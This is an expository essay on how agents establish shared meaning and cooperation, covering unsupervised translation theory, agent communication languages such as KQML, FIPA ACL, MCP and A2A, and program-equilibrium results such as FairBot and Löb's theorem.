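Even if a translation between two concepts exists, someone has to find it. Machine translation systems usually learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, which agents meeting for the first time do not have. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when a program could translate without such pairs. Its mathematics does not depend on who the speakers are, although the work was motivated by whale communication.

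Goldwasser and colleagues describe a program that takes a set of messages in an unknown language, a list of candidate translators, and a "prior", which assigns a plausibility to every possible English text. The program picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. They illustrate this with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". A reader who knows no Welsh also has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" is in every English one. Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, so it should mean "shark". "Eog" occurs with "siarc", so it is probably "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". The puzzle can be solved because speakers of both languages describe the same food chain.

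In the mathematical version, English has words for n things, and each thing is involved in d known facts on average. The other language has words for r of these things. A number α between 0 and 1 measures how far the speakers of the two languages agree about the facts. With m messages, the share that the program translates wrongly is at most of the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m).

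More messages shrink the second term but not the first. If there are few facts about each animal, two animals may have the same place in the food chain, and more messages won't make it possible to tell them apart. If α halves, d must quadruple to keep the first term the same. Languages with more to express are therefore easier to translate, and agents with less common ground can make up for it with more detailed knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations of artificial languages with about ten words.

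The second model drops the assumption that messages have any internal structure. It relies on speakers of both languages avoiding certain nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A wrong translator will sooner or later produce such nonsense. Suppose that each wrong translation has a one in ten chance of being nonsense, and that the program starts with a million wrong translators. Each has a chance of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of getting through 100 messages without being caught, so about 27 will remain. After 200 messages, there will probably be none.

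Both models assume that the correct translator is on the list and that it never gives two messages the same translation. They also need a good prior for what the speakers would want to express, which may be harder to get for whales than for two delivery robots working in the same city.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate a language that AI agents had invented through training, without using paired examples. One agent, the Sender, saw a photograph and sent a message of six symbols, chosen from 64. The other, the Receiver, had to pick out the photograph from ten. A translation program then learned from the agents' messages and from English captions of photographs in the same collection, without being told which caption went with which message. The researchers varied how similar the nine wrong photographs were to the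 right one. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Wrong photographs, if the right one shows a giraffe | Receiver picks correctly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| **Other giraffes** | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| **Other animals** | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| **Anything** | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| **One from each of nine other categories** | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| **Any of these, with untrained agents** | 13.6% | 0.07 |

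The same method scored 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions into English, though it had fewer captions to learn from. The translations from the agents' language usually named the main object in the photograph, but sometimes added things that were not there, such as a computer mouse. A separate program that rated how well each text matched its photograph gave human captions 0.29 on average, the best set of translations 0.19, and translations of random messages 0.15. The best set's score was therefore less than a third of the way from the random-message score to the human score.

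The experiment shows that the messages have enough structure for a program to recover some of their meaning under favourable conditions. In this case, Sender and Receiver shared one pretrained vision network, and the English captions covered exactly the kind of scene that the agents were describing. The agents that had to tell one animal from another sent the most varied messages, and these were the hardest to translate, so a large vocabulary does not make up for a lack of common ground. This does not contradict the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues that richer languages are easier to translate, because richness there means more facts about each thing, not more varied messages.

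Levy and colleagues did not test whether the translations were good enough to act on. They suggest translating a message into English and back, and having the Receiver judge how much of the original remains. That would be a better test for cooperation, because a translation can resemble a caption and still omit the one detail the Receiver needs.

### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that there is always a correct translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says, "Gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all three are present whenever one is. Quine argued that the linguist could write several dictionaries that conflict with each other yet fit everything the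 speakers do or would do, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

Quine's view conflicts with the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues, who measure errors against a hypothetical perfect translator, pictured as a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. If Quine was right, two equally fluent mermaids could give different translations, and the error rate would depend on which one the researchers consulted.

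Quine's argument conflicts with Wentworth and Lorell more narrowly, over the premise that agents agree on observables. They already accept that agents can make the same predictions with different internal variables. Quine's argument also doesn't affect mediation and redundancy, because an agent can check each of them within its own model. But before we can say that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, we must establish that Alice's X₁ is Bob's X₁ and that both divide what they see into the same pieces, which is itself translation. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the agents can agree on some way of dividing up the observations.

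To see what depends on this premise, suppose that Bob calls the coin's faces "zig" and "zag", and that both agents start out considering every bias equally likely. Alice's predictions then stay the same if she swaps heads and tails, so the two models agree perfectly whether "zig" means heads or tails. In both cases, the theorem applies and Bob's variable determines Alice's. But when Bob thinks the chance of zig is 0.6, the chance of heads is 0.6 if "zig" means heads and 0.4 if it means tails.

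Alice and Bob can clear this up by watching a single flip together. Quine claims that some alternative translations would survive every test of this kind. These may be the least worrying for cooperation, because if Alice asks for a rabbit and Bob understands her to want undetached rabbit parts, he brings her the same animal. The danger comes from differences that would show up in a test nobody has run yet. The theorem covers only the chosen observables, so Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. For example, they could agree about every flip of the coin and still expect different things to happen if someone bends it. Designers can reduce this risk in the situations they have thought of by publishing a standard list of terms for their agents.

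### Shared variables with different uses

Even a perfect translation can leave two agents unable to cooperate. In Cat and Dog, both models had correct information about whether the light was on but interpreted it differently. In the theorem's terms, Alice and Bob may share a variable perfectly but have different policies for responding when it changes.

Two agents may also want the same variable to have different values. If Alice and Bob control one thermostat, and she wants the room at 18 degrees while he wants 24, a shared concept of temperature lets them state their disagreement precisely but does not resolve it.

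Alice may also care about something that fails redundancy. Suppose she wants a household robot to look after a painting because it is the original. If a very good copy would look the same to all the robot's cameras, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether the painting is the original, and the theorem does not guarantee that her concept corresponds to anything in the robot's model. The robot could share all her concepts of colour, shape and position, predict everything its cameras will record, and still treat replacing the original with the copy as no change.

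## Fixing a shared protocol and vocabulary in advance

Two agents do not have to work out a translation when they meet if their designers have already agreed on a protocol, which sets out how to write messages and what they mean. For example, a program whose author has read the PostScript standard starts its file correctly on the first attempt, even if the computer running it and the printer receiving the file have nothing else in common.

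A common format also saves more work as the number of agents grows. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, more than 150 organisations support Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents from different companies. If 150 organisations had one agent each and every pair needed its own translator, they would need 150 × 149 / 2 = 11,175 translators. With a common format, each organisation would write only one, and its agent could then exchange messages with all the others before seeing how any of them behave.

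### KQML and FIPA ACL

Around 1990, the US defence research agency DARPA started a project to help programs share knowledge. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) describes how the project's members divided the problem into three parts. Programs had to translate between their formal languages, give each term the same meaning, and make clear whether they were stating something, asking about it or requesting it. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) dealt with the third part.

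In one example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent called Joe asks a server for the price of a share in IBM. Four fields carry the meaning of the message:

| Field | Joe's entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | ask-one | Requests a single answer |
| **Content** | PRICE IBM ?price | States the question, with "?price" as the unknown |
| **Language** | LPROLOG | Names the formal language of the content |
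| **Ontology** | NYSE-TICKS | Names the vocabulary that defines "PRICE" and "IBM" |

Other fields name the sender and receiver and give the message a label. The server repeats the label in its reply so that Joe can match the reply to his message. The reply has the act "tell" and the content "PRICE IBM 14".

Software that delivers KQML messages ignores the content except to find where it ends, so the same software can carry messages about shares, flights or rain. But the ontology field contains only the name of a vocabulary, so Joe and the server must already have the NYSE-TICKS vocabulary itself. Its definitions must specify whether 14 is in dollars and whether it is the last sale price or a buyer's current offer.

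The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body with 56 members in 2002, designed a similar language called FIPA ACL. In its standard (FIPA, 2002), a message can have 13 fields, and only the act is compulsory. An agent that cannot process a field can reply with a "not-understood" message. Designers may add their own fields, but FIPA does not define what these mean.

A standard field can cause trouble even when both agents follow the rules. The "reply-by" field gives the latest time, by the sender's clock, that the sender would like an answer. Suppose Alice's clock runs ten minutes ahead of Bob's, and she asks for a reply by 12:00. Bob answers when his clock shows 11:55, thinking he is early. Alice's clock shows 12:05, and she may already have gone to another supplier.

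### Rules about what the sender believes

The designers of both languages defined acts by the mental states of the agents. Labrou and colleagues define "tell" so that the sender must believe the content and know that the receiver wants the information. The second condition rules out unsolicited news, so they suggest a separate act for it.

A deeper problem with the first condition is that compliance is hard to verify. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, examined whether an independent observer could determine that an agent complies with such rules. Anyone who has a message can check its form. But Wooldridge explained in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999) that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions like those in FIPA's definitions to a program.

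Suppose the share-price server has a price of 14 in its database, flagged as an hour old, and sends 14 anyway. An engineer could read every line of its code and still be unable to say whether the server believes the price is 14. Singh argues more generally in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that even complete knowledge of an agent's construction does not settle what it believes or intends. Joe cannot even see the code. He can rely on the form of the server's messages, but he cannot check whether the server follows the rule that is supposed to give them their meaning.

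Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that has an exact definition for programs. A program knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the whole system could be in, given the program's own current state. For example, a weather program sets a variable to 1 only when its sensor is wet, and the sensor gets wet only when it rains. If the variable is 1, it must be raining, so the program knows this and may inform others. A certifier could prove that the program follows the rule, but would need its code and a model of everything that affects it, and Joe has neither for another company's server.

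### Promises that an observer can check

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has the form

C(x, y, G, p),

where x is the agent that owes it, y is the agent to which x owes it, G is the group in which they are dealing with each other, and p is the condition that x has to meet.

An agent that informs another of something commits itself to the truth of what it says. If the server reports a price of 14 and the exchange's records show 15, the server has broken its commitment, even if it believed the price was 14. Under the older rule, a server that made an honest mistake would have complied. Singh also commits the sender to believing what it says, but accepts that others can seldom check this except by catching the sender in a contradiction.

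Suppose that Alice sells machine parts, and on Monday she promises Bob 100 of them by noon on Friday. Her message creates the commitment

C(Alice, Bob, market, 100 parts arrive by noon on Friday).

An observer needs only the message and the warehouse's delivery record to tell whether Alice has kept her promise. She has kept it if 100 parts arrive on Thursday and broken it if only 60 have arrived by noon on Friday. The observer does not have to determine whether she planned to deliver, planned to cheat or had no plan.

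The deadline matters because Singh's own formula for a promise requires only that the condition eventually become true. If Alice had promised 100 parts without a date, no observer could ever establish that she had broken her word, because the parts could still arrive later.

Commitments can also replace the fixed list of acts. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) argues that a few standard acts rarely suit every application, so developers give them extra, undocumented meanings. It recommends that each application define its own acts in terms of commitments. A car-hire market, for instance, could define "reserve" as the hire firm's commitment to hold a car until 6 p.m. and the customer's commitment to pay a fee if they don't turn up.

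### What MCP and A2A specify

Two protocols now dominate discussion of how language-model agents should connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to outside tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to one another.

*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as open source in November 2024. In December 2025 the protocol passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The fifth version came out on 28 July 2026, and *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits. According to the release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries the protocol version and details of the program that sent it, so any copy of a server can handle the request without a record of earlier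 ones. When the maintainers mark a feature for removal, they must keep it for at least another 12 months.

A tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a name, an optional description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the fields its input may contain and the type of value each field takes. In an example from the MCP specification, a weather tool takes a "location", which can be any string and is described as "City name or zip code". The string "10115" fits the schema, but it is a postcode in both Manhattan and Berlin. Whether the user gets the right forecast depends on how the agent and the tool's author understand the description.

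Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June (Google, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each agent using A2A publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address in a set format. Other agents can look up the card and send that agent tasks. Version 1.0 added signatures to the cards, which can show who issued a card but not whether the agent is as capable as the card claims. A2A does not specify how an agent completes a task internally, so agents with quite different architectures can use it.

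The designers of KQML expected a formal vocabulary behind each message. MCP and A2A convey much of the meaning through descriptions that a language model reads. A developer can therefore offer a new tool without first writing an ontology for it, but the agents need a common human language as well as the protocol. Testing does not remove the need for that language. The official MCP kit for Ruby passes all of the project's conformance tests, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, but no test of the kit can establish that everyone who uses a weather tool means the same thing by "location".

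### A valid booking for the wrong date

Suppose a travel program in New York books a room through a hotel's agent in London. The hotel's schema has two fields: "arrival", a string described as "arrival date", and "nights", a whole number. The traveller wants to arrive on 7 April 2027 and stay two nights.

1. The travel program writes the month first, as Americans do, and sends "04/07/2027" and 2.
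2. The hotel's software checks the message against the schema and accepts it, since it contains a string and a whole number.
3. The hotel's agent reads the day first and reserves a room from 4 July.
4. It replies "confirmed" and repeats "04/07/2027" and 2.
5. The travel program finds that the reply matches its request and informs the traveller that the booking for 7 April has gone through.

Each message is valid, and the confirmation makes each agent more confident in its own interpretation. The mistake becomes apparent when the traveller arrives in April and the hotel has no room.

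A few trial bookings might not have revealed the problem. A year has 144 dates on which the day is 12 or lower. On 12 of these, such as 5 May, the two orders give the same date, just as the start and goal of the maze had the same coordinates in either order. On the other 132, or 36 per cent of the year, the hotel silently books the wrong day. When the day is higher than 12, as on 25 April, the hotel's agent reads the day first and gets 25 as the month, so it has a chance to notice the error.

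The designers can fix this by requiring the form 2027-04-07. But if a traveller lands at 1 a.m. on 8 April, the travel program may give 8 April as the arrival date, while the hotel expects 7 April because the guest needs a room for the night of the 7th. The designers can also define "arrival", but the words of that definition may be similarly ambiguous in other cases.

Zaccarini and Masolo's *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies* borrows a distinction from earlier work that explains why a schema cannot rule out such failures. Logical semantics connects the symbols of a formal theory to a mathematical structure, while real-world semantics concerns how people apply those symbols to actual things. Two agents can share a theory and agree on which of its sentences are true, yet connect the sentences to different situations in the world.

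In the hotel example, the agents could share an ontology which adds that a guest leaves "nights" days after "arrival" and that only one party can book a room for any night. These rules can hold whether the stay starts on 7 April or 4 July. More rules could exclude more readings, but they would still only relate symbols to other symbols. Zaccarini and Masolo therefore warn that assuming agents understand each other because they share an ontology can lead to serious mistakes that are hard to detect.

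Agents can still make a particular mistake less likely by using something they already interpret the same way. If the travel program had added "Wednesday" to the date, the hotel's agent could have noticed that 4 July 2027 is a Sunday.

### Small standards and negotiated formats

One objection to standards is that no committee can foresee every situation agents will meet, and nobody can force every developer to comply. KQML had both problems. Its designers let communities add new acts as long as their members agreed on what the acts meant, and the language developed many dialects.

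A smaller standard can avoid much of this by fixing only enough for agents to work out the rest. *tap* (Kim, 2026) describes a protocol of this kind that let Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex work on the same software. The sender saves each message as a text file with a few standard details at the top, then notifies the receiver. If the notification fails or the receiver restarts, the receiver can still read the file. The protocol fixes how messages are delivered, and the agents write the rest in ordinary language.

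Over 27 days, the project accepted 209 changes to tap itself, with a human operator making the major decisions. Even this small standard needed correcting, because name clashes sent some messages to the wrong agent until the project gave each agent one official name.

The project also gives some reason to have different models work together. Reviewers recorded a defect or asked for a change in 69.8 per cent of reviews when a different model had written the code, and in 53.1 per cent when the same model had. However, Codex was reviewing Claude's work in 245 of the 262 mixed reviews, and reviewers were not assigned at random, so the difference may come from the two models' roles and working conditions.

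Agents can also negotiate formats themselves. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols and finds two that let agents negotiate schemas while they are running. In Agora, a well-known protocol of this type, agents can begin in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they agree on a written description of a format, and ordinary programs can then handle those messages without a language model.

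Agreeing on a format in advance saves money only if the agents use it often enough. Suppose a language model costs 2 cents for each message in ordinary language, while agreeing on a format and writing the programs costs 1 dollar, after which messages cost almost nothing. The agents recover the dollar after 50 messages. If they exchange 1,000, they pay about 1 dollar instead of 20, but for a single question ordinary language is cheaper.

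Sander and colleagues also discuss a trade-off that researchers identified in work related to Agora. A protocol can handle many kinds of message, use few computing and network resources, or be easy for any agent to adopt, but it cannot do as well as possible on all three. They expect agents to end up using several protocols in layers rather than just one.

Negotiating a protocol can lead to the same misunderstanding it is meant to prevent. If the travel program and the hotel's agent agree to write dates "in the usual numeric form", each may use its own country's format. An example in the agreement helps only if it fits one interpretation and not the other. Writing 25 April as "04/25" would show that the month comes first, but writing 5 May as "05/05" would fit either order.

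But the agents do not have to negotiate a complete ontology. Zaccarini and Masolo imagine someone who believes in the Greek gods and always says "Zeus is in bad mood" before it rains. A listener who thinks the world is only a series of states of a matrix can still learn to expect rain when he hears this. He rejects the speaker's account of the weather, but the message helps him because it reliably comes before something he can observe.

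Enforcement is a smaller problem when agents want the same outcome. A travel program that writes dates in a format no hotel accepts can't book rooms, so its developer has a reason to follow the standard. In a mixed-motive problem, an agent may gain by sending a false message that follows the protocol. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob can promise to cooperate and then defect, which earns him 4 instead of 3 if Alice cooperates.

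Public commitments can change this if someone can penalize agents for breaking them. Suppose Alice and Bob have both promised to cooperate, and their market fines any agent 2 points for breaking a promise. If Alice cooperates, Bob gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − 2 = 2 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 2 = −1 by defecting. He now does better by cooperating whatever she does, and the same is true for her. To decide whether a fine is due, the market needs only a record of the promise and the move that followed. It also needs a way to collect the fine, such as a deposit, because otherwise an agent could defect, leave and return under a new name.

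## Cooperating by reading the other agent's program

A fine for broken promises works only if someone can collect it. Agents that can read each other's programs may not need a collector, because each can check what the other will do before acting. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that a charity using an AI system to decide how much to give other charities could publish the system's source code. Another charity's system could then read the code before deciding what to give in return.

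In a mixed-motive problem such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice has no guarantee about what Bob will do. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A shared way of thinking would not give Alice a guarantee, because a partner who reasons exactly as she does can also work out that defecting scores a point more whatever the other player does. Reading Bob's program might give her one, even if its author used another programming language and quite different concepts. If she can establish that Bob cooperates exactly when she does, she can safely cooperate without knowing anything else about him.

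### Programs that cooperate with copies

In a program game, where each program can read the other before acting, a pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer could gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this term in 2004. His example was the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described in the 1980s. If Bob is this program, Alice gets 3 if her designer submits the same text. Any other text makes Bob defect, so Alice gets at most 1.

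Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1. For example, two programs could check each other's text and then have Alice always cooperate and Bob cooperate 60 per cent of the time. She would average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and he would average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Neither designer could gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would then always defect. Programs that read each other can therefore enforce a very unequal deal as well as a fair one, and the designers still have to settle on one.

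The designers also have to agree on the exact text of the program. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one designer who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both designers had the same idea, but the texts differ, so the programs defect and each gets 1. The same happens if one designer works in C++ and the other in Python. A designer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would need to know their texts beforehand. A program can't always test whether another one behaves the same way, because no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs.

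Programs that look for copies of themselves thus turn a mixed-motive problem into a coordination problem, like the lever game but with a vast number of levers. Designers may find this easy to solve if they can talk beforehand, but if they work separately, they will almost certainly write different program texts.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can reason about what the other program does instead of comparing texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes one such program, FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so the axioms also allow proofs about what programs do. If the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

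Two FairBots cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious, since each program seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that they asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do. About 95 per cent guessed that the proof searches would fail and the programs would defect.

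Let □P mean "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem is that if arithmetic proves

□P → P,

then arithmetic proves P. It might seem that □P → P should be provable for every statement, since it only means that P is true if it has a proof. According to the theorem, arithmetic can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if S has a proof, then P".

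1. Suppose S has a proof. Arithmetic can verify that proof, so it also proves that S has one. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if S has a proof, then P is true.
3. This conclusion is exactly what S states, so steps 1 and 2 are a proof of S.
4. Since S has a proof, P follows from step 2.

Let Alice and Bob be two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement "Alice cooperates with Bob" and B the statement "Bob cooperates with Alice".

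1. Alice's code implies □B → A, and Bob's code implies □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Combining these steps gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The derivation uses only what each program does when it finds a proof, so the programs can otherwise differ in their text and be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided these share enough arithmetic to carry out the derivation. *Robust Cooperation* gives the example of two FairBots, one that assumes arithmetic is consistent and one that assumes it is inconsistent. They can still cooperate, which is good evidence that a guarantee of cooperation does not require a shared way of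 thinking.

If Alice were written to defect once she had proved that Bob will cooperate, she would not be FairBot, and she could not get 4 this way. Bob reads her actual code, and without the line that makes her cooperate when she finds a proof, step 1 fails and he has no proof to find. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* makes the same point about two FairBots in separate rooms that print their choices at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, but no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it.

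The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues consider a program that defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and cooperates otherwise. This program seems more generous than FairBot, and it never takes advantage of a cooperator. But replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the derivation above shows that two such programs will prove that they both defect. They then defect and get 1 each, even though they are fully transparent and inclined to trust each other.

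### Limits on the length of proofs

FairBot as described is not a real program, because its search never ends if no proof exists. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* (2016), Andrew Critch addressed this with a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. With a limit of ten characters, it would defect even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof would not fit. The question is whether two such programs cooperate when k is large, or whether the proof they need is always longer than k characters.

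Let p(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Critch proved that p(k) is then provable for every k above some threshold, as long as f(k) grows fast enough. If checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. For two FairBots, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than the logarithm.

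If the limit of k characters is high enough, a proof that two programs with that limit cooperate fits easily within it. Most of the argument is the same for every k. The rest grows with the number of digits needed to write k, because the proof has to mention the limit. In binary, a limit of one trillion characters takes only 40 digits to write.

The theorem also covers programs with different texts and different limits, but each program must then search further when the other is longer. Under one choice of functions that the theorem permits, a program's limit must rise by more than 6ℓ² characters above the basic limit if the other program has ℓ characters. If the other program has 1,000 characters, the increase is more than 6 million characters.

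A short proof can still be hard to find. A program that tried every string in alphabetical order, with 100 possible characters, would have 10⁴⁰ strings of exactly 20 characters to try. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of the proof depend on how each designer wrote the program, so this shortcut works best for similar programs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues left open how to build a FairBot that runs on an ordinary computer and how much two versions could differ and still cooperate.

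### Copying what the other program does

Running the other program is often easier than proving something about it. Alice could simulate Bob, with her own code as his input, and copy whatever he does. But if Bob did the same, neither simulation would ever finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action.

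Suppose both players submit this program, with ε = 0.1. Each simulation has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so a chain has nine simulations on average, and about one chain in 200 has more than 50. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, however long the chain is.

A larger ε makes the chains shorter but gives defectors more free cooperation. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma follow a simple rule, under which a player gets 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose that Bob cooperates with Oesterheld's program with probability p. The program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so Bob's average payoff is

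1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

Bob gets 1 + 3ε if he always defects (p = 0) and 3 if he always cooperates. Defecting is no better than cooperating if 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3. Since his payoff is linear in p, no mixture of the two actions does better than both.

| ε | Average simulations between two copies | A constant defector gets | The program gets against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
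| **0.01** | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| **0.1** | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.8** | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

In the last row, defecting scores more than the 3 points from cooperating, so the equilibrium no longer holds. It holds in the first three rows, but the program still loses a little to a defector, which FairBot never does. But the program can deal with partners that are hard to prove anything about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, which may be impossible to analyse but can still be run.

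### Four programs that cooperate with one another

If one designer chooses proofs and another chooses simulation, their programs might be as incompatible as two differently worded copy programs. In 2022, Oesterheld proved that they are not. His theorem covers four programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **FairBot** | It can prove that the other cooperates |
| **Conditional program** | It can prove that if it cooperates, the other does too |
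| **PrudentBot** | It can prove that the other cooperates with it, and that the other defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ |
| **Simulating program** | Always with probability ε, and otherwise if the other cooperates in the simulation |

Any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. The program that cooperates only with copies is incompatible with all four.

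The proof for a mixed pair is shorter than the proof for two FairBots. Let Alice be FairBot and Bob be the simulating program, with A and B defined as before.

1. Alice cooperates if she finds a proof that Bob does, so □B → A.
2. If Alice cooperates, Bob does too, either by chance or by copying her, so A → B.
3. Together these give □B → B.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves B.

Alice finds this proof and cooperates. Bob either cooperates at once or sees her cooperate in his simulation and copies her. If Alice were the conditional program, she would not need Löb's theorem, because step 2 is the statement she is trying to prove.

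Alice and Bob can cooperate without recognising each other's method. Alice never runs Bob's code and Bob never proves anything about hers, but each one's cooperation depends on the other's in a way the other can use. The theorem covers only one game and four programs that researchers designed with this kind of cooperation in mind. Oesterheld also lets the proof searches run without limit. Critch and colleagues listed a PrudentBot with bounded proofs as an open problem.

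PrudentBot's extra condition shows how easily compatibility can fail. *Robust Cooperation* introduced it because FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, earning a payoff of 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. PrudentBot checks how the other program treats a constant defector, and defects if the other program would cooperate even then. This check requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a defector only because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and in an inconsistent system every statement has a proof. Without the assumption, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot defects against a defector.

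The original PrudentBot cooperated only with programs that were certain to defect against a constant defector, so it would defect against the simulating program for any ε above 0. Oesterheld replaced certainty with the threshold θ. Suppose Alice is PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 and Bob is the simulating program with ε = 0.1. Bob defects against a constant defector with probability 0.9, which is below Alice's threshold, so she defects. Bob then cooperates with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies her defection. Alice averages 1.3 and Bob 0.9, when mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3. Lowering θ to 0.9 or ε to 0.05 would solve the problem, but two designers who have never spoken have no reason to choose compatible values.

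Whether PrudentBot's caution is worth this risk depends on who the other players are. *Robust Cooperation* compares the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker. Oesterheld told Filan that a program written by a strategic opponent is different, because the opponent may have picked it at random from a set of programs, some of which cooperate only with programs that treat an unconditional cooperator well.

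No program can be the best choice against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of its code. *Robust Cooperation* also describes versions of FairBot that require increasingly strong assumptions before they cooperate. If a program decides by proofs of this kind and defects against an opponent that always defects, it fails to cooperate with the versions that require the strongest assumptions.

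Other games may have several cooperative outcomes. *Robust Cooperation* points out that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot in these games face a coordination or bargaining problem that their proofs do not resolve. Alice and Bob may each be able to verify any deal they reach, but she may be looking for a proof of one deal while he looks for a proof of another.

### Three or more players

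With three players, the obvious extension of Oesterheld's program simulates both of the others. If ε is 0.1, each run starts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 further runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow without end. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. Either it cooperates at once, or both of its simulations have to finish, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below one half, the solution that applies is h = ε/(1 − ε), which is only 1/9 when ε is 0.1.

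Sometimes it is enough to simulate one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 for itself. Suppose that Alice always defects, while Bob and Carol copy a random player. Bob defects if he simulates Alice, or if he simulates Carol and she defects. The probability q that he defects, which is the same for Carol, is therefore

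q = (1 − ε)/2 + q(1 − ε)/2 = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Alice gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each of the others who defects. If ε is 0.2, q is 2/3, so she loses 4/3 on average and does better by cooperating. The equilibrium holds as long as ε is at most 1/3.

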